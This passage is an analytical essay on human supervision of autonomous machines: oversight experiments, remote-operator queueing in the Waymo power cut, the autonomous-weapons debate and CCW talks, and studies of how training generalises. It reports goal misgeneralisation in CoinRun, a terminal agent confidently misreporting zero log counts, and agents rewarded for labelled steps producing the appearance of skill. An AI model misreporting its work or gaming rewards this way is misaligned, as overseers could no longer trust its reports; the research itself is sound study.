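Most teams rescued every victim, and the number rescued did not differ detectably between the robots. Rescue counts measure competence, so they did not reveal the difference in control. The experiment tested whether volunteers used their power to take over decisions. It did not test responsiveness, because the simple, rule-based robots always gave up a decision when a volunteer claimed it.

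Volunteers took back more decisions when the robot described the possible consequences of each option than when it showed which features had affected its rating or gave no further explanation. However, the overall control score did not detectably rise. Intervening more often takes attention, and with descriptions of consequences, low scores were more frequently due to volunteers feeling unable to exercise control.

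A smaller experiment suggests that people are poor judges of their own control. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people without medical training to play a physician in a pandemic, with three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. Each participant sorted sixteen patients alone, then did three more rounds with software. In one round the software gave advice, in another it sorted the patients the participant assigned to it, and in another it sorted all of them after the participant gave it instructions. Participants' ratings of their control did not differ significantly between the four rounds, even though the software made every decision in one of them. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

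Decisions followed the ethical guidelines most often when people and software divided the patients between them. The compliance rate when the software decided alone was not significantly higher than when participants worked without help. Across all rounds, 54 per cent of decisions complied. The researchers had made beds so scarce that full compliance was often impossible.

How the participants coped with this scarcity is good evidence for human supervision. Many realised that following the guidelines for each patient would leave no beds for worse cases later. They broke the rule by sending some severely ill but otherwise fit patients to the ward, and complied better overall. But each round had only sixteen patients, and participants did not report much time pressure.

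Both experiments included only conditions that the software had been built for. Both also used volunteers who were not professionals in the field, and real firefighters or doctors might intervene more often. In Verhagen and colleagues' study, though, each person watched only one robot and had a screen listing the relevant facts, which is much easier than watching twelve drones through smoke.

### When every vehicle asks at once

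Suppose a company runs 100 driverless vehicles. Each asks a remote operator for help once an hour, and an answer takes two minutes. The work comes to

100 × 1 × 2 / 60 ≈ 3.3 operators

Four operators could handle the requests, but some would arrive together and have to wait. If requests arrive at random and call lengths vary as queueing theory usually assumes, the average wait is about two minutes with four operators and 24 seconds with five, so the company hires five.

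That number is safe while the vehicles run into trouble independently. One meets a fallen branch and another a badly parked lorry, but the hourly total rarely goes far above 120, and five operators can answer 150. A change in the environment removes this independence because it affects every vehicle in the area at about the same time.

If each vehicle now sends ten requests an hour, operators receive 1,000 requests an hour but can handle only 150, so the backlog grows by 850 an hour. The company would need at least 34 operators to keep up. In practice, a vehicle that has stopped to wait may send no further requests, in which case the backlog cannot exceed 100. Even then, operators handle only 2.5 requests a minute, and each vehicle drives for about six minutes before it needs help again. At any moment, about 15 vehicles are driving, 5 are being helped, and the other 80 are stopped, waiting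 an average of 32 minutes each.

The refinery has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its twelve drones each send ten requests an hour, for a total of 120, but the three operators can answer only 90. Boardman and McNeish list this problem among the reasons real-time supervision may not be feasible, along with blocked communications, events that move too fast, and information too complex for a person to process.

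On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers, and traffic lights across much of the city went dark. Residents filmed Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions while other traffic tried to get round them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and restarted it the next day.

Waymo explained within days that its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that a car may still ask a remote worker to confirm that choice. Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but that the power cut caused a spike in requests. The backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

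According to Waymo's own explanation, the software could largely handle dark traffic lights, and the checks meant to keep people involved became the bottleneck. The number of crossings does not measure how many cars stopped, how long they stopped, or how responsive they were, such as how reliably they followed Waymo's instruction to pull over and park. The number of stopped cars matters because many taxis waiting at a junction can hold up an ambulance, while one inconveniences only a few drivers.

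Power cuts are foreseeable, and anyone who knew the size of the fleet and the number of remote workers could have estimated what would happen if many cars requested help at once. The remote workers are therefore less responsible for the delays than the people who decided how many requests the cars should make and how many workers should answer them. Waymo announced software updates that would give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its work with emergency services.

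### Practising for surprise

Supporters of supervision can answer Bainbridge by training people as broadly as developers train software. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that is impractical. In her view, a very simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. A static picture of the control panel is not enough for practising with faults that appear as changes over time.

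Trainers cannot simulate unknown faults, but they can use known faults that are new to the trainee. Bainbridge concluded that such training should teach general strategies for working out what is wrong, because written procedures cannot cover every possibility. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to provide intelligence.

At the refinery, a trainer could freeze one drone's reported position during an ordinary exercise and see how long the operator takes to doubt it. In the next exercise, the trainer might hide the landing markers. The aim would be to teach operators a habit, such as checking a position against a second source, that also works for faults the exercises didn't include.

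The driving studies support only part of this. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover, but many had either repeated the first situation or faced a different one in the same session. The results show that practice helps, but not that it prepares people for something new. A direct test would train one group on a fixed set of faults and another on varied, unannounced ones, then give both groups a fault that neither had seen. It would also have to score what people did, because a fast reaction can be wrong.

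Better tools can reduce the skill that a takeover requires. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, describes a firefighting robot that proposes its next destination, explains the choice and drives there by itself. The operator can direct it without steering it through smoke by camera. Verhagen also found early evidence that people judge more accurately how far to trust a machine when they do tasks jointly with it. That is a reason to keep operators involved on ordinary days, when the drones can operate without them.

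### Spreading the requests and needing fewer answers

Training does not give a company more operators, but the company can avoid a queue by spreading requests out. If 100 vehicles each ask once in the same minute, five operators need 40 minutes to answer them all, and the average wait is nearly 20 minutes. If the same requests arrive evenly over 40 minutes, hardly anyone waits. The company could do this by sending vehicles into the affected area a few at a time. Spreading requests out cannot help when they keep arriving at 1,000 an hour, because five operators can answer only 150 an hour.

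If ten cars ask about the same dark junction, an operator could instead answer once for all of them. Grouped this way, the 1,000 requests become 100 questions, which five operators can handle. But a mistake would then send all ten cars the wrong way. These figures are calculations, and a company would have to test whether operators can recognise quickly enough that two requests are the same. The closest experimental support is Van den Bosch and colleagues' finding that decisions followed the guidelines most often when participants chose which patients to give to the software.

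The remaining option is for vehicles to act safely without an answer, using a fallback or a rule that people approved in advance. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. A person can shut down a process that can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, but a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. She concluded that people should not build a process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

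Five operators can answer 1.5 requests per vehicle per hour, so vehicles that would otherwise send ten requests an hour must handle 85 per cent of those situations without an operator. Waymo's software updates are a step towards this. Events in San Francisco also show that the fallback has to be safe when the whole fleet uses it, since stopping to wait may be sensible for one car but could block a city if hundreds do it.

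When a vehicle settles a question by itself, a person is less likely to consider it in the moment. People in the firefighting experiment rarely took back the decisions that the more autonomous robot had kept, which gives some reason for concern. Boardman and McNeish call limits and responses set in advance "prior control", and stress that the people who set them have a much greater burden to anticipate moral and legal complications. The company would again depend on its operators to handle changes that nobody anticipated.

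It can at least keep the number of vehicles within what the operators can handle when conditions are bad. If smoke makes each drone need two minutes of attention every six minutes, one operator can look after three drones, with no time to spare. The refinery's three operators could then manage nine, so at least three of the twelve should stay on the ground.

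## The view that some decisions should not be delegated at all

When three operators cannot supervise twelve drones, the refinery can keep some of them on the ground until the smoke clears. Supporters of a fourth view think a machine should never make certain decisions, even with clearer air, better software or more operators. Their main example is the decision to attack a person, so the debate is mostly about weapons that select their own targets.

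Opponents of letting autonomous weapons decide to kill rely on two arguments. The first is that nobody can foresee what such a weapon will do on a changing battlefield. The second is the moral objection that a machine should not decide to kill someone, however reliable it is. Better training might answer the first argument, but it would not answer the second. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, makes both arguments.

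### The argument from unpredictability

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who launch an attack must judge for themselves whether it is lawful and right.
2. They can do so only if they can foresee what the attack will hit and what harm it will do.
3. If a weapon selects its own targets, they have to make this judgement before they switch it on, for every strike it might carry out.
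4. A battlefield then changes in ways that neither the commander nor the weapon's training anticipated.
5. So the commander cannot foresee the strikes, and a weapon that selects targets there is not under meaningful human control.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the legal reasoning most fully. The laws of war place duties on people, such as "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A commander may therefore leave technical tasks to a machine, but not the judgement that an attack is lawful. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon fires when its sensors detect something that fits a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a tank. The commander does not know which tank it will hit, or when. Because nobody steps in later, the ICRC treats the attack as starting at activation. The commander must then assess every strike the weapon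 could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, and account for any changes she could reasonably foresee.

This requirement is hard to meet. If each strike independently has a 1 per cent chance of hitting something that the law protects, the chance of at least one such hit is about 18 per cent over twenty strikes (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 87 per cent over two hundred. In practice the strikes are unlikely to be independent, because a change that causes the software to make one error will probably cause it to make more.

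The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that attacks utility trucks which enemy soldiers have converted for their own use. If the soldiers leave and civilians fleeing in trucks of the same shape arrive, the weapon's sensors register the same thing as before, but it should no longer attack. People are even harder to judge, since a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states regard it as a surrender and others as a request to talk.

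Two early critics of autonomous weapons support different parts of the argument. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has stressed that nobody can predict what will happen when a weapon meets enemy machines running unknown software, which is a reason to doubt that training could cover everything a weapon might face in battle. The philosopher Peter Asaro compares killing in war to a trial, where the law requires a person to weigh the case, and concludes that people have a duty to make the decision themselves and may not hand it to an automated process.

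The conclusion applies only to places that change in ways that matter. The ICRC accepts that commanders can make the necessary assessment under strict limits on targets, area and time. It notes that armed forces mostly use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and with a person watching. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes banning only those that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and restricting the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons, whose use the ICRC compares to "blind firing", would probably cover software that keeps learning during an attack and swarms whose behaviour emerges from how their members interact.

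### Comparing the weapon with a soldier

Opponents of a ban reply that soldiers also misjudge situations they have never faced. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than people do, because engineers could program them to hold fire more readily and they would not be afraid or angry. He counted reliable target recognition among the daunting problems still to be solved. Opponents of a ban would therefore judge a weapon by whether it does less wrongful harm than the people it would replace.

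The answer can depend on how often conditions are unfamiliar. In an invented case, soldiers misidentify 4 per cent of targets in conditions like those of the weapon's training and 10 per cent in other conditions. The weapon misidentifies 1 per cent and 40 per cent. If u is the share of encounters in unfamiliar conditions, the two error rates are

weapon: 0.01(1 − u) + 0.40u

soldiers: 0.04(1 − u) + 0.10u

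The two error rates are equal when u = 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers if u is 5 per cent, and more if it is 20 per cent. Testers can measure the weapon's error rate in familiar conditions, but u depends on the next war, and the 40 per cent depends on conditions they may not have thought of. A comparative standard therefore needs foresight too. It is still a fairer test than perfection, since nobody knows exactly how soldiers would do in those conditions either.

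An average also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a weapon makes. Researchers probing image classifiers for weaknesses got them to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which hardly any soldier would do. This is a better reason to combine people and machines, so that each can catch the other's errors, than to exclude machines.

Another reply is that existing law already requires testing and caution. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of any new weapon. According to the ICRC, they must review the weapon again if the way it works changes, for example because its software has learned something that affects how it selects targets. Commanders must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. The ICRC agrees that a rigorous review should already lead to many of the limits it wants. But it doubts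 that reviews are enough, because states disagree about what the existing rules require.

The duty of precaution supports the comparative standard to some extent. The ICRC argues that a commander may have to choose another weapon over an autonomous one if the other weapon would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce harm to civilians. By the same reasoning, the duty would favour the autonomous weapon when it would cause the least harm.

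Error rates of this kind measure competence. A weapon could identify targets better than any soldier and still keep attacking after its commander had ordered it to stop because of a ceasefire. Anyone claiming that a weapon improves on soldiers would also have to compare how reliably each stops when ordered to.

### The moral objection

Many people would object even to a weapon that never misidentified anyone and always behaved as its commander expected, though the argument from unpredictability would not apply to it. In WUWM's *Killer robots*, an NPR report, the ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds describes leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm as a moral red line and adds, "That's not something that you can fix with better technology."

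The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that letting a machine choose whom to kill would be wrong because, even in war, someone who kills must acknowledge the other as a person. When a machine selects the victim, he says, nobody has decided whether that individual should live or die. The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a robot following its program is not disrespectful, just as a lion is not disrespectful when it hunts. Her argument covers only the robot, so Sparrow could still accuse the people who sent it of disrespect.

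A harder problem for the objection is that, as the ICRC itself insists, a person always decides to launch an autonomous weapon and carry out the attack. That person does not consider each target individually, but neither does an artillery officer who shells a trench, and few people think this makes artillery wrong in itself. Supporters of the objection can answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, sorts people into those to kill and those to spare, and that this sorting requires a person's judgement. The central disagreement is whether this difference matters morally, which no experiment can settle.

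Upholding the objection may also lead to more civilian deaths. If a reliable weapon would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, a supporter who regards the prohibition as absolute has to accept the additional deaths. But the objection is narrow, because it does not apply to a weapon that shoots down missiles.

The ICRC's legal paper sets ethical questions aside and defends the ban on targeting people by citing the risk of unlawful strikes, including on soldiers who are surrendering or wounded. A weapon that recognised surrender very well would weaken that argument but not Hinds's objection.

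### What better training and testing could change

The claim that people must judge the lawfulness of their attacks is about law and morality, so no fact about training bears on it. The claim that they must foresee the effects of those attacks is also normative, although somebody has to decide how much foresight is enough.

A weapon's design determines whether a commander has to judge every strike in advance. Engineers could build a weapon that requires a person to approve each target. That person could then take recent changes into account, provided that the communications link works and there is time to examine the target.

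How a weapon reacts to conditions outside its training and whether testers can find dangerous reactions beforehand are empirical questions. If training carried over well, a commander could predict how the weapon would respond even to changes she had not foreseen. She might know, for example, that it holds fire whenever its view is poor. But training cannot supply information that the sensors do not collect, such as who is driving a truck.

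### Matching the control to the situation

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini reject both a total ban and a single rule for all weapons. They propose that the required level of control should depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. A person must be able to prevent unlawful harm if the weapon malfunctions, must be accountable for the attack, and must be the one who makes the moral decision. The five levels adapt a scale by Sharkey:

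| Division of work | When the proposal allows it |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| Software selects targets and a person must approve each attack | By agreed exception, for targets fixed during planning, or in places such as deserts and the high seas where there are no civilians |
| Software selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | By agreed exception, for defence against objects such as incoming missiles |
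| Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Not allowed, unless the area and time are so narrow that the choice of target is clearly the operator's |

States would have to agree on the exceptions. A weapon that waits in the air for targets, learns its decisions from data or works in a swarm would normally need more human control, because each feature makes its behaviour harder to predict.

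The Israeli Harpy can fly over an area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radars to destroy. Its software is fairly simple, but the wait matters because the enemy may move a radar next to a school during those hours. A person who had to approve the attack could notice the school.

Requiring a person's approval deals with changed conditions better than giving them a right to stop the weapon. If the person has lost contact or is still thinking, a weapon that needs approval does not attack, while one that they can only stop goes ahead. Approval can still fail as a safeguard, however. Volunteers in the firefighting experiment rarely took decisions back from the robot, and a tired officer might approve a machine's targets just as readily. Jamming is again a problem, and it would put armies under pressure to ask for wider exceptions.

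### Rules for learned behaviour

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the main problem comes from machine learning. They regard the Harpy as an older weapon that behaves predictably. Their disagreement with Amoroso and Tamburrini is partly about where surprises come from. The Harpy responds predictably to a radar, even though what stands next to the radar is unpredictable. Learned software may make the response unpredictable as well.

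In an example from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, developers train a weapon on many kinds of landscape but test it only in temperate Europe. They adjust the software repeatedly until it does well there. This can make it worse in the tropics, even though its training included tropical landscapes. Its performance may also decline after deployment without its operators noticing.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would therefore apply stricter oversight to any military system that cannot function without machine learning that carries such risks and that uses this learning, with some autonomy, to contribute to decisions about lethal force. The rule would cover even software that only advises a commander, because people often defer to faulty advice. Developers would have to test these systems in changed conditions, investigate failures and keep monitoring performance after deployment.

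Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise "meaningful human control" for lacking measurable criteria, and find the American standard of "appropriate human judgment" no better. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for instance, does not define how large a software update must be before it requires new tests, or how often engineers should check a model that keeps learning. They also expect any fixed treaty to go out of date, so they prefer a voluntary group of states that would keep revising shared standards while each government tested its own weapons. They do support outright bans on software that decides to launch nuclear weapons and on software that commands soldiers.

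Simmons-Edler and colleagues make a persuasive case for separate rules for weapons with learned behaviour, because that behaviour can change without anyone rewriting the software. But they rely on examples and earlier research, and do not measure how often such weapons fail. A voluntary group in which governments check themselves would also have little power over a government that wanted to deploy a weapon quickly. Most of the proposed standards concern competence, such as identifying targets reliably, but the same tests could include an order to break off an attack, to measure whether a weapon still obeys orders when conditions change. Simmons-Edler and colleagues are wrong to place the ICRC among supporters of a blanket ban, since the ICRC rejects one in its own papers.

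### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and takes decisions by consensus. A group of government experts adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it called for testing in realistic and variable conditions. It did not ban targeting people, and the drafters had removed an earlier provision limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The draft reflected the argument from unpredictability much more than the moral objection.

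In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC called for specific bans and restrictions by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August, warning that the world was "dangerously close" to machines that target people (Al-Monitor, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the November conference start negotiating a set of rules, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV.

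The conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to that. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that an expert group has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations refused the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, but the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

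About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The number of supporters varies with the proposal. In October, 163 states at the UN General Assembly's First Committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, which NPR published as the conference opened, counted at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable, including France, Germany and Italy. The United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, and Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda.

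Any member of the convention can block an agreement, so some observers want supporters to write a separate treaty, as states did with landmines in 1997. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, but it might still influence others. According to WGCU, the United States never ratified the landmine treaty, yet over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile.

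## How far training in varied conditions carries over to new ones

How well an autonomous weapon's training carries over to new conditions partly determines whether a commander can predict how it will react to unforeseen changes. Researchers can test this by training a system in one set of conditions, then changing those conditions and measuring how it behaves.

### The coin at the end of the level

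In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a computer game in which software generates each level and the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right-hand end. When the researchers tested the agents on levels where the coin was somewhere else, the agents still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward during training, so nothing had favoured getting the coin as the goal.

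Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. An agent that died or got stuck had lost its skills. An agent that missed the coin but still reached the end had kept its skills and used them for the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The score alone would not have distinguished these failures, because both scored zero.

When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, agents ran past it less often. This supports the training view and fits the later maze experiments, in which a few per cent of suitable training levels could be enough. Nobody gave the agents an order, so the experiment measured which goal an agent pursued rather than whether it was obedient.

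The remedy also relied on hindsight. Langosco and colleagues knew to vary the coin's position because they had set up the confusion themselves. Refinery operators who don't suspect that their drones avoid orange vests have no reason to change the colour of the vests. A method for finding such hidden assumptions without knowing in advance where to look would help.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

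*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind for terminal agents, language models that work on a computer by typing commands and reading the output. The software, AGNI, has OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempt a task eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, the same model, in a separate role, lists the solution's assumptions, such as that a folder is writable or a tool is installed. It then designs a change to the computer that makes one of them false.

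AGNI alters tasks by changing what the agent can see, which tools it has, what it is permitted or able to do, or how the computer responds to its commands. The instruction and the program that checks the result stay the same, and the agent is not told about the change. AGNI keeps an altered task only if the original solution now fails, an adapted one works, and GPT-5.5 solves the task in at least one of eight fresh attempts.

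In one task, an agent had to count the lines in log files that contained each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI stored the same text in a different encoding, which put an extra zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search found nothing and gave no error message. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 treated the zero counts as suspicious, repeated its search and reported that the words did not occur. A person reading that report would have had no reason to doubt it. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, examined the raw bytes in one of its attempts, worked out the encoding and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8.

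Singh and colleagues call the loss of performance the adaptation gap. If P_base is the share of attempts that succeed on the original tasks and P_novel the share that succeed on the altered ones, then

adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

They tested seven language models, with five attempts at each task. The three sets of tasks come from different collections. These are the averages over the seven models:

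| Task collection | Pairs of tasks | Success on original tasks | Success on altered tasks | Adaptation gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% | 26.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16.5 |

The gap looks smallest on Terminal-Bench 2 partly because the models started with a lower success rate there. Relative to its original level, their success rate fell by about 37 per cent on the first collection, 41 per cent on the second and 29 per cent on the third. All these figures measure competence, because an attempt counts as a success if the finished work passes the check.

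Scores on familiar tasks did not reliably predict scores on altered ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5 per cent of the original tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 89.4 per cent. On the altered versions, GPT-5.4-mini fell to 61.9 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.2 per cent, so someone who chose between them by their original scores would have picked the model that did worse on the altered tasks.

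The gap is not an estimate of how often real-world changes would defeat these models. AGNI searches for changes that break a working solution, whereas most changes to a computer break nothing, so its tasks are harsher than ordinary use. But it also discards every change that GPT-5.5 could not overcome in eight attempts, so the worst cases are missing. GPT-5.5 also judged the realism of the changes, rating 72 per cent of them as recognisable, real-world changes or better. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to build and judge the tests may introduce biases that their checks miss.

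### Noticing, understanding and doing something else

An agent could fail an altered task because it lacks information about what has changed, or because it cannot adapt even with that information. To separate these causes, Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instruction, without advice on how to respond. On Endless Terminals, this recovered 71.7 per cent of the adaptation gap on average, with individual models ranging from 59.2 to 82.1 per cent. The models could therefore regain most of their lost competence when told what had changed.

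This is encouraging for supporters of human supervision, because an operator who knows that the log files are in a new format can restore much of the agent's performance with one sentence. But she has to know about the change first, and in the log-file case her main source of information was the agent's mistaken report.

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20, a model from xAI, recognised that something had changed in about 80 per cent of their attempts on the altered tasks. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5 per cent of attempts and found a working alternative in 77.5 per cent, compared with 55.3 and 47.1 per cent for Grok-4.20. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed method at least once in 40.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 9.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. A judge based on GPT-5.5 assigned these labels, so the comparison may favour GPT-5.5 somewhat. However, GPT-5.5 also had the higher success rate as measured by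 the checking programs, at 74.5 per cent compared with 35.5 per cent for Grok-4.20.

Extra reasoning time helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5 per cent of the altered tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 61.9 per cent at its highest. Kimi-2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did best at a medium setting and slightly worse above that.

### What training on altered tasks added

These comparisons involve finished models with different training histories, so they can't show what varied training does. To test that, Singh and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, several times from the same starting point. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts the same task several times and training favours the attempts that score above their average. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the finished work passed the check and 0 otherwise.

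Each version was trained on 8,000 tasks. One used only ordinary tasks, while the others used 4,000 ordinary and 4,000 altered tasks, so any improvement came from the variety and not from more data. The tests used 140 pairs of tasks that were not in the training. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives success on altered tasks as a share of success on original ones.

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Share retained |
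|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and altered versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and altered versions of the same 4,000 | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| The same, with the agent stating the purpose of each command | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

Ordinary training improved the model's performance on all the tasks but not its ability to carry skills over to new conditions. Training on altered tasks more than doubled its success rate under changed conditions and barely reduced its success on the original tasks. This is the best evidence here for the training view, because the comparison isolates the effect of variety and the tests included changes absent from the model's training. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved in the same way, from 24.6 to 35.5 per cent on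 the altered tasks.

In the version in the last row, the agent had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Singh and colleagues also tried rewarding these steps directly, and the results show that training can easily produce the appearance of a skill. When they rewarded the agent for trying new fixes after it had diagnosed a failure, it diagnosed or revised soon after a failure 88.2 per cent of the time, up from 31.5. But the share of its commands that failed rose from 17.0 to 41.2 per cent, and its success on altered tasks fell from 37.9 to 25.1 per cent. With a different reward, for recovering from failures and checking the result, the agent checked its work much more often but formally declared the task finished in only 0.3 per cent of attempts.

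Results from a second training method, ECHO, which also has the model predict what the terminal will print, limit what the main comparison proves. Trained with ECHO on ordinary tasks alone, Qwen3-8B solved 26.3 per cent of the altered tasks, almost as many as with GRPO training on 4,000 altered tasks. Learning how the computer responds apparently helped nearly as much as practising on altered tasks. That fits the theorem linking robustness to causal knowledge, but it weakens the claim that varied training is the only way to get such knowledge. The ECHO-trained model still did far better on the original tasks, solving 68.7 per cent, so it kept only 38 per cent of its success rate when the tasks were altered.

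The other result comes from TB-Lite, a collection that supplied no training tasks. The smaller model solved 2.7 per cent of the altered TB-Lite tasks after ordinary training and 5.0 per cent after training on both the original and altered versions of tasks. The larger model's success rose from 2.9 to 5.5 per cent on the altered tasks and from 17.2 to 18.9 per cent on the originals. The gain on altered tasks carried over to a new source of tasks, but it was small in absolute terms.

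AGNI made the changes even on TB-Lite, so training and testing drew on the same four kinds of change, designed by the same model. The experiment shows that practice with some broken assumptions helps with other, similar ones. A harder test would leave one kind of change out of training, for example by training on missing tools and strange file formats and testing on withdrawn permissions. Supporters of varied training need such a result, because the refinery's foam fits no category that the developers thought of.

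### Three familiar loads and two strange ones

Results from older and simpler learning systems give some idea of where training stops carrying over to new conditions. In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained software in simulation to decide every fifteen seconds how many copies of an online service to run, from one to ten. If there are too few, customers wait too long or get errors, which counts as a violation, and if there are too many, the operator pays for idle machines.

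The software trained on one pattern of demand, which wandered at random between 30 and 250 requests a minute. The researchers then tested it on five other patterns without further training. For comparison, they ran a simple rule that never trains at all and tries to keep the processors 70 per cent busy:

copies wanted = current copies × processor use / 70, rounded up

If four copies are running at 90 per cent, the number needed is 4 × 90/70, or about 5.1, which rounds up to six, so the rule starts two more. The table gives average violations for the rule and for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

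| Demand | Requests per minute | Learned controller (PPO) | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wandering (used in training) | 30–250 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Constant | about 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Regular waves | 50–200 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady rise | 50–250 | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden bursts | 50–300 | 13.7 | 30.0 |
| One sharp spike | 80–240 | 19.1 | 15.0 |

Demand stays within the range seen in training and changes gradually in the three patterns where the learned controller had no violations. The bursts exceed that range, while the spike stays within it but triples demand at once. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the controller generalises to the gradual patterns but fails to extrapolate to the abrupt ones.

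The study's own figures support only a weaker conclusion. The controller already had 12.6 violations on the demand it trained on, so 13.7 on the bursts is only slightly worse. Bursts seem to be difficult for any controller, and the learned one had fewer than half as many violations there as the fixed rule, at 24 per cent higher cost. Only the spike looks like a real failure to carry over, and its average covers five training runs that differed widely. The counts are best read as comparisons, since the worst algorithm in the study recorded almost 989 violations in a test described as having 240 decision steps.

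The table does show that zero violations on three new patterns gave very little indication of how the controller would perform on the next two. An engineer who had tested only the first three might have declared it robust. Wibowo and colleagues found a similar problem in a selection of published studies. They sorted the studies by which part of the interaction each had altered, and none had tested a change in the observation mechanism, which is the part that smoke and a failing radio link would alter at the refinery.

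Another advantage of the fixed rule is that anyone can work out what it will do under an untried pattern of demand, which helps with tracing. The study measured violations and cost, so it compares the two controllers' competence, not their responsiveness to an operator.

### When calm training works better

More variety in training is not always better, even for competence. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training agents for a noisy game, using 60 variations of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In the noisy versions, random disturbances to the rules of movement could occasionally put a character somewhere no legal move would have taken it. One group of agents was trained and tested in the noisy game, while the other was trained in the ordinary game and encountered the noise only in the test.

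The second group often did better. The pattern held at low and high noise levels and under two learning algorithms, and it also appeared when the change was more meaningful, such as letting ghosts teleport. Bono and colleagues compare it to learning tennis indoors, where a beginner can master the strokes without wind.

Their explanation is that the results depended on what the agents had experienced. The agents from the calm game did as well or better when both groups had tried much the same actions in the same situations. They did worse when the noise led to situations that the calm game rarely produced, because they had never practised in them. Calm training therefore relies on the new conditions requiring the same skills. In the refinery's case, flying in clear air may be the best way to learn to hover, but it gives no practice in finding people by their heat.

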